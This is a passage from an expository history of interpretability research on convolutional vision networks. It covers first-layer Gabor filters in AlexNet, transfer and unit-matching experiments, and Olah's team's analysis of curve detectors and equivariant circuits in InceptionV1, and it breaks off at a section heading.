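Zeiler and Fergus retrained AlexNet, came within 0.1 percentage points of its published error rate, and found flaws in the first two layers. The first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but few in between, and some were "dead", with no clear pattern. The second layer contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns that appear when samples are too far apart.

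They attributed the artefacts to the stride of four. For example, if a Gabor filter with a wavelength of five pixels slides over stripes of the same width, its output before the ReLU rises and falls every five pixels. A network that reads the output at every fourth pixel gets values proportional to

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31, 1

These values repeat after five readings, or 20 pixels, so the second layer receives the same sequence that a wave four times as broad would produce. A stride of two gives two and a half readings per cycle, which is enough to tell the two waves apart.

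Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters to seven by seven pixels and the stride to two, which are also the values in InceptionV1's first layer. They also found that a few filters came to dominate the layer during training, so whenever the root-mean-square of a filter's weights exceeded 0.1, they scaled the weights down to bring it back to 0.1. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer dead ones, and the artefacts in the second layer disappeared.

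The error rate of a single network on the validation images, set aside for testing, fell from 18.1 to 16.5 percent. The better filters may not account for the whole improvement, because Zeiler and Fergus also changed the stride of the second layer and connected the third, fourth and fifth layers fully instead of partly. Still, they had found a fault by looking at pictures of the filters, changed the network to fix it, and ended up with cleaner filters and a more accurate network. Well-formed Gabor filters in the first layer became a sign that training had gone well.

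### What "general" and "specific" meant in the transfer experiment

By 2014 Gabor-like filters in the first layer were so familiar that, according to Yosinski and colleagues, researchers who trained a network on photographs and didn't find them suspected badly chosen settings or a software bug. The filters seemed to form regardless of the task. A unit in the last layer, by contrast, stands for one category, such as "tabby cat", and is useless for a task without cats. Yosinski and colleagues called first-layer features general and last-layer features specific, and set out to find where in the network features change from general to specific.

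They needed a definition that they could measure. Features learned on task A are general, in their sense, to the extent that a network can use them for another task, B. The experiment had four steps:

1. Divide the 1,000 ImageNet categories at random into two sets, A and B, of 500 categories and about 645,000 images each.
2. Train one eight-layer network of AlexNet's design on A and another on B.
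3. Copy the first n layers of the A network into a new network and freeze them, so that their weights can no longer change. Give the remaining layers random weights and train them on B.
4. Compare the result with the network that learned B from the beginning, which classified 62.5 percent of the validation images correctly on its first guess.

They did this for every n from one to seven and for four different random divisions. A single network took nine and a half days to train.

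Accuracy may drop in the fourth step either because the copied features are too specific to A or because the experiment separated neighbouring layers that had learned to work together. To tell these causes apart, the group ran a control in which the frozen layers came from the B network itself. Those features already suit the task, so any drop in the control must come from the separation.

With one or two copied layers, both the transferred and the control networks did about as well as the original. From the third layer on, the transferred networks did worse. With three to five copied layers, much of this loss also appeared in the control, so it came mainly from separating the layers. With six or seven, the control recovered almost completely, so the loss that remained in the transferred networks was due to features being specific to A. The first two layers were general by this definition,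 and the generality of the second was a new finding.

Random divisions put several kinds of cat and dog in both sets, which makes the tasks similar. For a harder test, the group put 551 man-made categories in one set and 449 natural ones in the other. With seven copied layers, accuracy was 25 percentage points below the comparison network, compared with 8 points for the random divisions. Transfer from this more distant task still worked better than freezing layers with random weights. Accuracy fell quickly with one or two random layers and was near chance with three or more. The near-chance results may partly reflect a training failure, since the network with three random layers never began to learn.

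The random-weight result is important for the first layer because it rules out the possibility that any 96 filters would work. But the experiment measured whether filters can be reused, not whether two networks learn the same ones. The B network might have learned quite different filters and still done well with A's. The second layer also passed the test, and its units respond to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, as Zeiler and Fergus had found, so passing is not specific to Gabor filters. Even in the harder division, both sets of images were photographs from a single collection.

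### Matching units between separately trained networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared individual units across networks. They trained four networks with nearly the same design as AlexNet on the same images, starting from different random weights. Each network classified between 58.6 and 58.9 percent of the validation images correctly. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so a vertical edge detector might be unit 5 in one network and unit 71 in another. Li and colleagues therefore recorded every unit's activations at all positions in the validation images, and calculated how strongly each unit in one network correlated with each unit in the same layer of another. A correlation of 1 means that the two units' activations always rise and fall together.

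For each unit in the first network, they found the most strongly correlated unit in the second. The table gives the proportion of units whose best match had a correlation of 0.5 or less. The last column comes from a second test, described below, in which higher numbers mean worse predictions.

| Layer | Units | Without a match above 0.5 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
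| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

In the first layer, about 80 of the 96 units had a counterpart, and the best pairs were almost identical. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which picks up relationships correlation can miss, and found much the same pairs.

Two networks could cover every orientation equally well and still fail to match unit by unit, if training gave their units different phases. For example, two Gabor units can share an orientation, wavelength and envelope but differ in phase. When stripes of their preferred wavelength drift past, their outputs after the ReLU have a correlation of 0.59 if the phases are 45 degrees apart, and −0.15 if they are 90 degrees apart. The second pair would count as unmatched, even though both units detect stripes of the same width at the same angle.

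The second test allows for such cases. Li and colleagues predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The table gives the error without the penalty. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units was enough to predict a unit with an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 when all 96 could contribute and 0.517 under the heaviest penalty. The group also found sets of four first-layer units in one network that matched sets of four in the other. This is expected if the filters differ in phase, because a wave of any phase is a weighted sum of an even wave and an odd one, cos(x + δ) = cos δ cos x − sin δ sin x, and with ReLUs each of those two waves takes two units of opposite sign.

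Li and colleagues concluded that networks share small groups of features more reliably than they share individual units. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) extended this work by comparing the energy profiles of whole first layers instead of pairing filters.

The deeper layers matched poorly one to one, and weighted sums also predicted them poorly, even without the penalty. Li and colleagues did not know why. The deeper features may differ between networks, or the relationship between them may be too complicated for a weighted sum to capture. These results therefore give no reason to assume that deep units recur across networks as first-layer filters do.

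### The grounds for acceptance

The most direct evidence is the first-layer weights, which can be viewed as images and determine each filter's response to every possible input. Anyone can check whether a filter detects vertical edges by multiplying its 363 weights by the pixel values of an image patch and adding the results.

The weights don't show how much a filter contributes to naming objects. When Zeiler and Fergus trained a simple classifier on first-layer outputs, it recognised 44.8 percent of the images in Caltech-101, a collection of about a hundred object categories. With fifth-layer outputs, it recognised 86.2 percent. In the network studies of 2012 to 2015 described here, researchers also judged by eye that the filters were "Gabor-like". None of them fitted Gabor functions to the filters, as Jones and Palmer had done for cells in the cat. This is a small weakness for the claim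 that the filters detect oriented edges, which is plain from the pictures, but a larger one for any claim about their exact shape.

The second reason for accepting the finding was that similar filters formed from different random starts, in networks of different designs, on different sets of photographs, and for tasks with and without labels. This makes it very unlikely that they were an accident of one training run. But the evidence is less varied than it seems, since almost all of these networks learned from photographs. There is also a selection effect if researchers take missing Gabor filters as a sign of a bug and adjust the settings until they appear, because the networks they publish will then show more agreement than training alone would produce.

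First layers trained on images "often" learn Gabor filters and colour blobs, as Birchfield puts it in a 2026 textbook, but there are exceptions. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) presents a network built entirely from convolutions, in which the usual Gabor filters appeared in the third layer instead of the first. In one of Tamura's two-stream networks, 11 of the 128 first-layer filters stayed flat, with no structure. Some later descriptions are therefore too strong, such as the claim in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) that first layers trained on images always converge to Gabor filters and colour blobs.

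Researchers also had reason to expect these filters, because physiologists had found similar receptive fields in animals, and sparse coding and ICA had derived similar filters from photographs. Neither result depended on AlexNet's design or how it learned. The pattern was familiar from decades of research, so pictures of it in a new kind of network were probably easier to believe than pictures of a strange pattern would have been. However, sparse coding and ICA learned from the same sort of data as the networks, so their results are good evidence that photographs favour such filters but weaker evidence about what a classifier gains from them.

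In their textbook *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville caution that many learning algorithms produce edge detectors when applied to natural images, so finding them doesn't show that a particular algorithm is the right model of the brain. For example, the Gabor filters in AlexNet can't show that the visual cortex learns by adjusting its connections as AlexNet does, because sparse coding also produces such filters. But when a method such as PCA fails to produce them, that is evidence against it as a model of the brain.

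These grounds strongly support the claim that first layers trained on photographs usually learn oriented edge filters, mainly because anyone can check the weights. The weights of deeper layers could not be viewed as pictures, no theory of image statistics had predicted a detector for dog faces, and Li and colleagues could match few of the deeper units between networks. Olah and colleagues therefore had to find other evidence when they later proposed that curve detectors are universal too.

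### Doubts about single units in deeper layers

Researchers usually interpreted each deep unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already raised a more basic objection by asking whether this method reveals anything special about individual units.

The activations of a layer with n units form a list of n numbers, which one can treat as a point in n-dimensional space. Looking at one unit means measuring how far the point lies along one axis of that space. One can just as well measure along any other direction, by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. If φ(x) is the list of activations for image x, and v is a list of weights, the score is

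φ(x) · v = φ₁v₁ + φ₂v₂ + … + φₙvₙ

For a single unit, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Szegedy and colleagues chose the weights at random and collected the images with the highest scores.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units with the images that had the largest activations along random directions in the same layer's activation space. In a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were mostly 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom. The top images for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. Both sets seemed equally coherent. When the test was repeated on AlexNet with ImageNet photographs, the images for both single units and random directions again appeared to share a meaning. The paper concluded that the information lies in the space as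 a whole rather than in individual units.

This result casts serious doubt on top images as evidence that a unit detects what those images have in common. Similar images tend to have similar activations, so they get similar scores in almost any direction, and the few highest-scoring ones will often have something in common whether or not the network uses that direction.

Szegedy and colleagues' experiment is weaker evidence that units have no special status. They judged coherence by eye from small sets of images and looked only at the strongest responses. They acknowledged that this analysis does not explain how the network behaves on other inputs. The experiment also concerned high layers, so it does not affect the case for first-layer filters, which rests on their weights rather than on the images that activate them most.

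*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) measured how well units match human concepts instead of judging this by eye. The method uses images in which people have outlined objects, materials and other concepts, and calculates how well the area where a unit is active overlaps with the area of each concept. In AlexNet, the scores fell significantly when the space of activations was rotated at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. If all directions were equally meaningful, the scores should have stayed the same. For most concepts, the best single unit in the fifth layer also matched the concept better than the best mixture did. The units of a deep layer are thus easier to interpret than random directions, at least for the concepts people had outlined, but the comparison did not test carefully chosen combinations, which might do better still.

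## 2020–2021: how InceptionV1 builds lines and curves from edges

The random-direction and dissection experiments both used activations to assess deep units. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI used the weights as another source of evidence. They worked through InceptionV1 layer by layer, identifying what the units in one layer respond to before reading the weights leading to the next. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides about the project, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well and had covered about 80 percent of the early layers. The path they followed most closely leads from the Gabor filters of conv2d0 to a family of ten curve detectors in mixed3b.

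### Edges and colour contrasts in conv2d0

Most of the 64 units in conv2d0 are Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, as in other networks trained on photographs, but their shapes are messier than usual. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) illustrated first-layer filters with the cleaner weights of another version of InceptionV1, built with the software library TF-Slim. They thought the weights were likely cleaner because of batch normalization, which the original network lacks, but did not test this. Batch normalization rescales each channel during training so that its values keep a similar average and spread, which helps the error signal reach the first layers of a deep network. The original also predates Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

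In InceptionV1 and other vision networks, Gabor filters almost always come in reciprocal pairs, a filter and its negative. In the nine-pixel example from the first section, a dark-to-light edge can lie at eight places between neighbouring pixels. The filter responds to the edge at two of them and its negative responds at four others, so the pair covers six of the eight.

Rotating an odd-phase filter by 180 degrees has the same effect as reversing the sign of every weight, so a reciprocal pair of odd filters (a filter and its negative) is one template in two orientations. An even filter looks the same after this rotation, so its negative is a separate template. Colour-contrast detectors behave like odd filters. Rotating a detector for green on the left and purple on the right by 180 degrees swaps the two colours, as does moving both hues halfway round the colour wheel.

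### Complex Gabors in conv2d1

Each unit in conv2d1 mixes the 64 first-layer channels. In a complex Gabor unit, the large positive weights connect to Gabor filters of similar orientations, including both members of reciprocal pairs. It therefore responds to an edge whichever side is dark and tolerates small shifts in the edge's position, as complex cells in the cortex do.

If one filter of a pair has the weighted sum s, the other has −s. After the ReLUs, their outputs are max(0, s) and max(0, −s), which add up to the absolute value |s|. For the five-pixel pair in the first section, this total was 0.61 for a centred edge in either direction.

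The five-pixel pair still misses edges further from the centre, and an even-phase filter can fill in for it there. The even filter from the first section had the weights −0.14, 0, 1, 0, −0.14, which add up to 0.73, so it also responded to uniform light. Subtracting the mean, 0.15, from each weight removes that defect and leaves

−0.28, −0.15, 0.85, −0.15, −0.28

The table gives the summed outputs of the odd pair, of the even filter with its own negative, and of all four filters.

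| Input | Odd pair | Even pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0 0 0 1 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.03 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Light-to-dark edges at the same places give the same values. A unit that adds the four outputs responds to an edge anywhere in the patch but not to a blank wall. Its response still depends on how close the edge is to the center.

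The response varies less for stripes of the preferred wavelength. If the even and odd filters respond equally strongly, the four outputs add up to |cos x| + |sin x|, where x is the position of the stripes under the filter. This total stays between 1 and 1.41. The energy model squares the outputs before adding them, which gives exactly 1 at every position. ReLUs can't square a number, but the sum of their outputs comes close to this constant response.

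Max pooling between the two layers also adds some tolerance, because the unit responds the same way wherever the edge falls in a three-by-three neighbourhood.

In this arrangement, which Olah's team called "union over cases," the network detects several variants separately and then combines them. *Zoom In* describes another example much deeper in the network, tracing units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads through three layers. The two sets inhibit each other, and a later unit takes positive input from both and responds to a dog's head facing either way.

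Other units in conv2d1 detect colour contrast with more tolerance than the first layer does, respond to edges over a wider range of orientations, or respond to gradual changes in brightness. Some are hard to label. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, examined one that Olah's team could not classify and found a mixture of brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabors.

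### Lines and small curves in conv2d2

The filters in conv2d2 are the first since conv2d0 to cover more than one position. Each covers a three-by-three block of positions spaced four image pixels apart. About a quarter of the layer's 192 units are line detectors, which respond more strongly to one long line than to the several parallel stripes that strongly activate a Gabor filter.

Some invented weights illustrate how this preference can arise. Suppose a conv2d2 unit receives the output of a vertical complex Gabor with these weights:

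| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

If the complex Gabor outputs 1 wherever there is a vertical edge, a line down the middle of the block produces 3, and a segment that covers only one of the middle positions produces 1. Vertical stripes across the whole block activate all nine positions, which gives 3 − 3 = 0. The positive weights along the line make the response grow with the line's length, and the negative weights beside it suppress the response to repeating textures.

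Real line detectors combine many channels, including colour. In a circuit that Olah and colleagues describe in the article on equivariance, horizontal colour boundaries excite a horizontal line detector and vertical ones inhibit it, so the detector responds more strongly when the colour changes across the line than when it changes along it. Contrast units of every hue have the same effect, so the detector responds to a colour change almost regardless of which colours are involved.

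The layer also contains tiny curve detectors, corner detectors, units for diverging lines and a single detector for very small circles. The curve detectors combine short Gabor segments. A detector for an arch, for example, combines a rising edge on the left, a level one at the top and a falling one on the right. The circle and diverging-line units use the same early edge detectors in different arrangements. The circle unit responds to edges at right angles to lines running outwards from the centre, while the diverging-line units respond to edges along those lines. All these units respond moderately to incomplete versions of their shapes.

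Two kinds of unit in conv2d2 are particularly important for the later curve detectors. Concentric-curve units prefer several nested curves of increasing radius that face the same way. Olah's team believed these units help later detectors respond to curves of many sizes. Combed-edge units respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out from it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. They also respond to curves, and later curve detectors take input from them.

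### From early curves to curve detectors in mixed3a and mixed3b

The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. A unit with a small receptive field could hardly tell such a curve from a straight line. In conv2d2, where the field is 19 pixels wide, the curve is less than one pixel away from a straight line at the edge of the field. The gap grows to about 8 pixels with the 59-pixel field of mixed3a, and to about 21 with the 91-pixel field of mixed3b. These distances are r − √(r² − h²), where r is the radius and h is half the width of the field.

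Curve detectors in the earlier layers conv2d2 and mixed3a respond strongly to curves facing one way and weakly to curves facing the opposite way. Olah's team called these weak responses echoes. They may occur because an arch and a bowl are both horizontal in the middle, so a small detector receives some of the same edges from both. The curve detectors in mixed3b have no echoes.

A curve detector in mixed3b takes most of its input from line detectors and from the earlier, less selective curve detectors in mixed3a. An early detector connects to a later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, with positions eight image pixels apart. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues showed the grid for two detectors that face the same way. Strong positive weights trace the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. At each point along the arc, an early detector for a similarly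 oriented curve excites the later one. Early detectors facing the opposite way inhibit it all along the arc.

Suppose an early detector outputs 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one, and the arc passes through five positions. A later unit that only adds up the five outputs produces 5 for its preferred curve and 1.5 for the opposite one, so the echo remains. Suppose the later unit also receives input from the opposite-facing early detectors, with a weight of −0.3. For the preferred curve, these detectors output 0.3 at each position, which reduces the total from 5 to 4.55. For the opposite curve, they output 1 at each position, which reduces the total from 1.5 to 0. Moderate inhibition can therefore remove the echo while only slightly reducing the main response. The numbers are invented, but the signs and the layout match the weights in the network.

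When an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later one's, its positive weights are often stronger on one side of the arc. On a circle with a radius of 60 pixels, the tangent turns by about 15 degrees between the centre of the five-by-five grid and its left or right edge. A slightly tilted early detector therefore fits one end of the arc better than the other, and its weights are larger at that end.

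These grids simplify the network in one respect. Most of the curve detectors are in the branch of mixed3b with five-by-five filters, as Gorton notes, and this branch first uses 1×1 filters to compress the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32. The compressed channels are hard to interpret because each often mixes unrelated features. Olah's team therefore multiplied the weights of the two steps together to get a direct connection from each early curve detector to each later one. This ignores the ReLU between the steps. *Visualizing Weights* describes ways to check whether such a shortcut is misleading, for example by calculating how much the later unit would change if the earlier one changed slightly, with a real image as the input. (*Visualizing Weights* leaves the details to future work.)

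The many small weights are another gap in the analysis. Researchers look at the strongest connections first, and there are too many weak ones to inspect individually. Each weak connection contributes little, but their combined effect could matter, and Voss and colleagues did not know how much of the computation they had missed. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the curve detectors' weights that anything unrelated to curves also causes strong responses, but they did not understand what many of the smaller weights do.

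The same method also works forwards, from a detector to the units that use it. Curve detectors in mixed3b feed units in the next layer, mixed4a, that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which plausibly need curves. Circle detectors form repeatedly as the network gets deeper. Small curves combine into a small circle in mixed3a, and large curves combine into a large circle in mixed4a, with much the same pattern of weights. Curves that face away from the middle form a shape the team called an evolute, which appears at a medium size in mixed3b and a large size in mixed4a.

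### Combing

Curve detectors respond slightly more strongly when short lines cross or touch the curve at right angles, on the inside or the outside. Olah's team called this effect combing. It also occurs in line detectors and other shape detectors built from lines, and the team saw it in curve detectors from many networks, including some trained on Places365 scene photographs. There is also weak evidence for combing in animals. In an experiment that searched for the best stimulus for a neuron in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, one of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines pointing outwards.

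The team considered several explanations for combing and did not settle on one. Many curved objects in modern photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face, so a detector that responds to both may reflect the training data. Combing might also make curve detectors useful for recognising fur, or it might increase contrast, since perpendicular lines differ more in orientation from the curve than a plain background does.

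Alternatively, combing may be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the detectors. A line detector should respond to an isolated line and ignore a field of parallel stripes. In the example above, parallel lines inhibited the line detector directly, but such inhibition grows without limit as the stripes get stronger. The network could instead use an edge detector P that responds to lines perpendicular to the main one and excites the line detector. In conv2d1, lines perpendicular to an edge detector's preferred orientation inhibit it, so stripes parallel to the main line would switch P off.

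Suppose P outputs 0.2 on an ordinary background and feeds the line detector with a weight of 0.5, which adds 0.1. Parallel stripes reduce P to zero, which removes that 0.1. Stronger stripes can't remove more, because a ReLU output never falls below zero. But perpendicular lines next to the main one may raise P to 1, which adds 0.5. The line detector then responds more strongly to combed lines, although this serves no purpose of its own.

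If the objects in the photographs cause combing, it should weaken in a network trained on pictures without wheels, clocks or fur, whereas it should persist if the wiring is responsible. Combing also occurs after training on Places365, but this is consistent with both explanations because photographs of scenes contain such objects too.

### Weights that rotate with the feature

The line and curve families have the same structure throughout: several copies of one feature in different orientations, with weights that turn along with them. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance. In mathematics, a function f is equivariant under a set of transformations if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

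f(g·x) = g·f(x)

For the curve detectors, f(x) is the list of ten outputs at one position in image x. Rotating the image by 36 degrees around that position should shift each output to the next detector in the family. The values may change slightly because the detectors' orientations in InceptionV1 are not perfectly evenly spaced.

Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so the network doesn't need a separate copy of a filter for each position. It must still learn rotated, resized and recoloured copies.

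If both layers have rotated families, the weights between them should depend only on the relative angle. Let T be a rotation that turns unit a into T(a) and unit b into T(b). Then

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where the grid of weights on the right is also turned by the same angle. Four early curve detectors and four later ones, each 90 degrees apart, have 16 grids of weights between them but only four relative angles. Four grids therefore determine the other twelve.

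Simpler circuits create or remove this kind of symmetry. High-low frequency detectors in mixed3a respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other, which often marks the boundary between an object and a blurred background. Their two inputs, one for fine texture and one for smoothness, have no orientation, so the detectors' orientation comes entirely from the weights, which rotate from one detector to the next. Other units combine green-purple contrast detectors in every orientation to detect a green spot surrounded by purple, or the reverse, and have no preferred orientation. Their weights follow the same pattern as the high-low circuit's, with inputs and outputs exchanged.

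Olah and colleagues chose the curve circuit in this comparison for its clean weights and even spacing, so it makes the network look tidier than it is. They also warn that natural families are inexact. A copy may be missing, or one member may be wired slightly differently or have an exception that the others lack. Rotation matters less in deeper layers, where left-right mirrored pairs become more common.

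To test whether it had identified the families of rotated units correctly, the team trained a rough imitation of InceptionV1 in which half the units had to have 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond the same way regardless of rotation. The team did not tune the model, and it classified images very badly. But the layer corresponding to mixed3b still developed detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bulges and parting fur, all of which come in rotated families in InceptionV1. The design guaranteed that units would have rotated copies, but not that any of them would detect curves. The result is moderate evidence that curve detectors are a natural solution for such networks, since the team judged the resemblance by eye.

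A proof published in January 2026 helps explain why families like these might form. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a network is equivariant as a whole, each of its layers must be equivariant too, apart from neurons that have no effect. The proof assumes that the network's weights are identifiable, which means that any other weights giving the same overall function differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the neurons.

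The first layer of a network that ignores mirroring shows the idea behind the proof:

1. Mirroring every image leaves the output unchanged.
2. Mirroring every first-layer filter has the same effect as mirroring every image, so it also leaves the output unchanged.
3. The original and the mirrored weights therefore give the same function, and by assumption they differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of the filters.
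4. So the mirrored copy of each filter must already be somewhere in the layer, unless the filter is its own mirror image.

The proof covers several activation functions for which mathematicians have established identifiability. Deep networks with ReLUs, such as InceptionV1, are not among them, and reciprocal pairs are part of the reason. Adding the two rectified outputs gives |s|, but subtracting them gives

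max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s

so the pair can pass its input to the next layer as if there were no ReLU. A network can then rearrange its computation in ways that go beyond reordering neurons.

Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated both cases with small networks trained on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 and encouraged to treat mirrored images consistently. With tanh, an S-shaped function that the theory covers, the 64 first-layer filters were largely symmetric or had a mirrored partner, sometimes with its sign reversed. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, a network trained to reproduce its input developed many pairs of filters that were negatives of each other. Passing signals on unchanged helps with that task, so reciprocal pairs can form for a reason unrelated to complex Gabors, although the experiment does not show that this happens in InceptionV1.

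The theorem also does not apply to InceptionV1, since cars and dogs are usually upright in its training images and the network need not respond to a rotated photograph as it does to the original. The proof makes families of rotated features less surprising, but it does not predict that mixed3b would contain ten curve detectors.

### A network with weights set by hand

If the description of the curve circuit is right, someone should be able to build the circuit from it. Olah wrote a small Python program that set a network's weights without copying them from InceptionV1, and Nick Cammarata later extended it. The artificial network has hundreds of neurons over five layers, with about 50,000 parameters. Gabor filters combine into simple line-like units, which combine into lines and small curves, which then combine into full curve detectors. At each step, the positive weights follow the line or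 curve that the unit detects. Since the weights rotate with the feature, the program can use one rule for a whole family of units that detect the same feature at different orientations.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested the artificial and natural detectors on the same drawn curves and found similar responses over a range of radii and orientations. The artificial detectors were less robust to changes in colour and texture, which the trained network handles with extra connections from other families.

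The experiment is a much stricter test of the account than checking whether it plausibly explains the largest weights, because a vague or mistaken account would probably not yield a working curve detector. It shows that the described mechanism is sufficient to detect curves in simple drawings. InceptionV1 may still use other mechanisms, since two networks can respond similarly to drawn curves but differently to photographs, and the artificial version omits the small weights that nobody has explained. The artificial version also lacks robustness to colour and texture, so the account was incomplete in that respect.

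Olah reports that removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks from the trained network made it misclassify animals that faced right. This supports the team's interpretation of the dog-head circuit, where the weights had suggested separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads.

### Linking separate edges into a contour

The curve detectors in mixed3b join edges along a continuous curve within 91 pixels. People can also see a contour when its pieces are separate and lie among many distracting edges. Vision scientists call this ability contour integration, and many have thought it requires connections between neighbouring cells in the same layer, or feedback from later layers. Networks such as AlexNet and InceptionV1 have neither, because signals in them pass only forwards.

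Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025), in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, tested whether AlexNet could detect contours. They filled each 512-by-512-pixel image with 256 small Gabor patches on a slightly irregular 16-by-16 grid. In half the images, 12 of the patches were aligned along a path to form a contour, and the rest had random orientations. Each of these images had an otherwise identical partner in which the 12 patches on the path were also randomly oriented, so the network could only tell the two apart by the patches' alignment.

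Doshi and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the outputs of each layer to say whether a contour was present, with 50 percent as chance:

| Version of AlexNet | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Random weights | below 60% |
| Trained on ImageNet | 68% |
| Trained on ImageNet, then on contours | 94.3% |

The last version succeeded mainly in its deeper layers. Training only through the second convolutional layer gave 59.6 percent accuracy, compared with 91.5 percent through the end of the convolutional part. To rule out the simpler strategy of looking for nearby patches with similar orientations, they moved the patches on the path sideways by up to 8 pixels, about half the width of a patch. This preserved both cues but broke the smooth line, and accuracy dropped almost to chance.

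The group suspected that the gradual growth of receptive fields was essential, and built four variants of AlexNet to check. These "PinholeNets" have the same number of layers and filters, but their receptive fields in the fifth layer are only 11, 17, 31 or 33 pixels wide, compared with 195 in AlexNet. When trained to detect contours from that layer's output, they reached 52, 57, 62 and 71 percent accuracy, while AlexNet reached 89. The PinholeNets were also somewhat worse at recognising objects, so Doshi and colleagues stopped another AlexNet's training early, when its object recognition was about as good as theirs. It still reached 89 percent on contours, so poorer object recognition can't explain the PinholeNets' lower scores.

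They also compared the networks with 78 people, who saw the two images of a pair one after the other and chose the one with the contour. The contours in the 1,000 pairs turned by 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees from one patch to the next. People did well on the straighter contours and worse as the bends grew sharper. A network trained on all degrees of curvature did not show this decline, and its results for individual pairs had a correlation of only 0.19 with people's accuracy.

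The group then trained 16 networks, each on a single curvature, from 0 to 30 degrees in steps of two. The network trained on 20 degrees matched people best, with a correlation of 0.77, close to the limit of 0.79 set by variation between people. The group had expected the network trained on straight lines to match best. Picking the best of 16 networks raises the correlation, but is unlikely to explain one this high across 1,000 pairs. Networks with the classifier attached to other layers also matched people best near 20 degrees. Training on 60 or 75 degrees gave negative correlations.

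These experiments show that a feedforward network can link separate edges into long contours if its receptive fields grow gradually. They do not show that people do it this way, and Doshi and colleagues expect lateral connections and feedback to help in the brain. Training on photographs alone produces little of this ability. ResNet-50, a deeper and more accurate classifier, reached only about 69 percent without training on contours, and a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of an image directly, reached 58 percent. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are therefore better evidence that classifiers learn to combine neighbouring edges than that they learn to trace the whole outline of an object.

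## 2020–2021: testing whether curve detectors detect curves

The wiring described in the previous section can be read as an algorithm only if its units are labeled correctly. If a unit labeled a curve detector actually responds to clock faces, the weights leading into it must be interpreted differently. Olah's team therefore also tested the ten curve detectors in mixed3b by measuring their responses, as physiologists do with cells.

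### The argument from edges to curves

The team chose curves for practical reasons. Researchers already accepted edge detectors, but many doubted that units for ears, cars or faces existed. Olah and colleagues placed curve detectors on the boundary between the two groups. Curve detectors are only a few layers beyond edge detectors, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the pixels. Curves are also easy to draw, which allows experiments that would be laborious with dog heads. The team hoped to persuade sceptics that at least curve detectors exist or, failing that, to find out more precisely what they disputed.

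This choice rests on an inference about the whole network. If first layers contain meaningful features that recur across networks, it would not be very surprising to find such features in the next few layers too, connected in similar ways. The inference assumes that whatever makes edge filters common and readable also applies in deeper layers. That was doubtful, because nobody can view deeper weights as pictures, and Li and colleagues had matched few of the deeper units between networks.

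Curves are also a favourable case because the team knew what to look for. Fukushima had designed a curve-detecting layer in 1970, and physiologists had reported cells tuned to curvature in the macaque. Success with a feature that is easy to imagine is weaker evidence that the same methods would work on units whose feature has no name.

Some sceptical researchers argued that networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns people can't see. Others argued that interpretable units matter less than uninterpretable ones. Olah and colleagues thought the dispute was hard to settle partly because people lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a detector for a texture that usually accompanies the object.

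### Four separate claims

The team distinguished four meanings of the claim that a unit "detects curves." The last column gives an example of a result that would count against each.

| Claim | Meaning | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The unit responds to the curve, not to something that often accompanies curves | It stays active when the curve is gone but the rest of the clock remains |
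| Generality | It responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | It responds only to thin black lines on white |
| Purity | It has no second, unrelated function | Some strongly activating images contain no curve |
| Family | Together, the units cover all orientations | No unit responds to curves facing up |

Units can satisfy some of the claims without satisfying the others. A unit that detected both curves and dog noses would satisfy causality but fail purity, and ten perfect detectors that all responded to left-facing curves would fail only the family claim.

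### Images optimised for a unit

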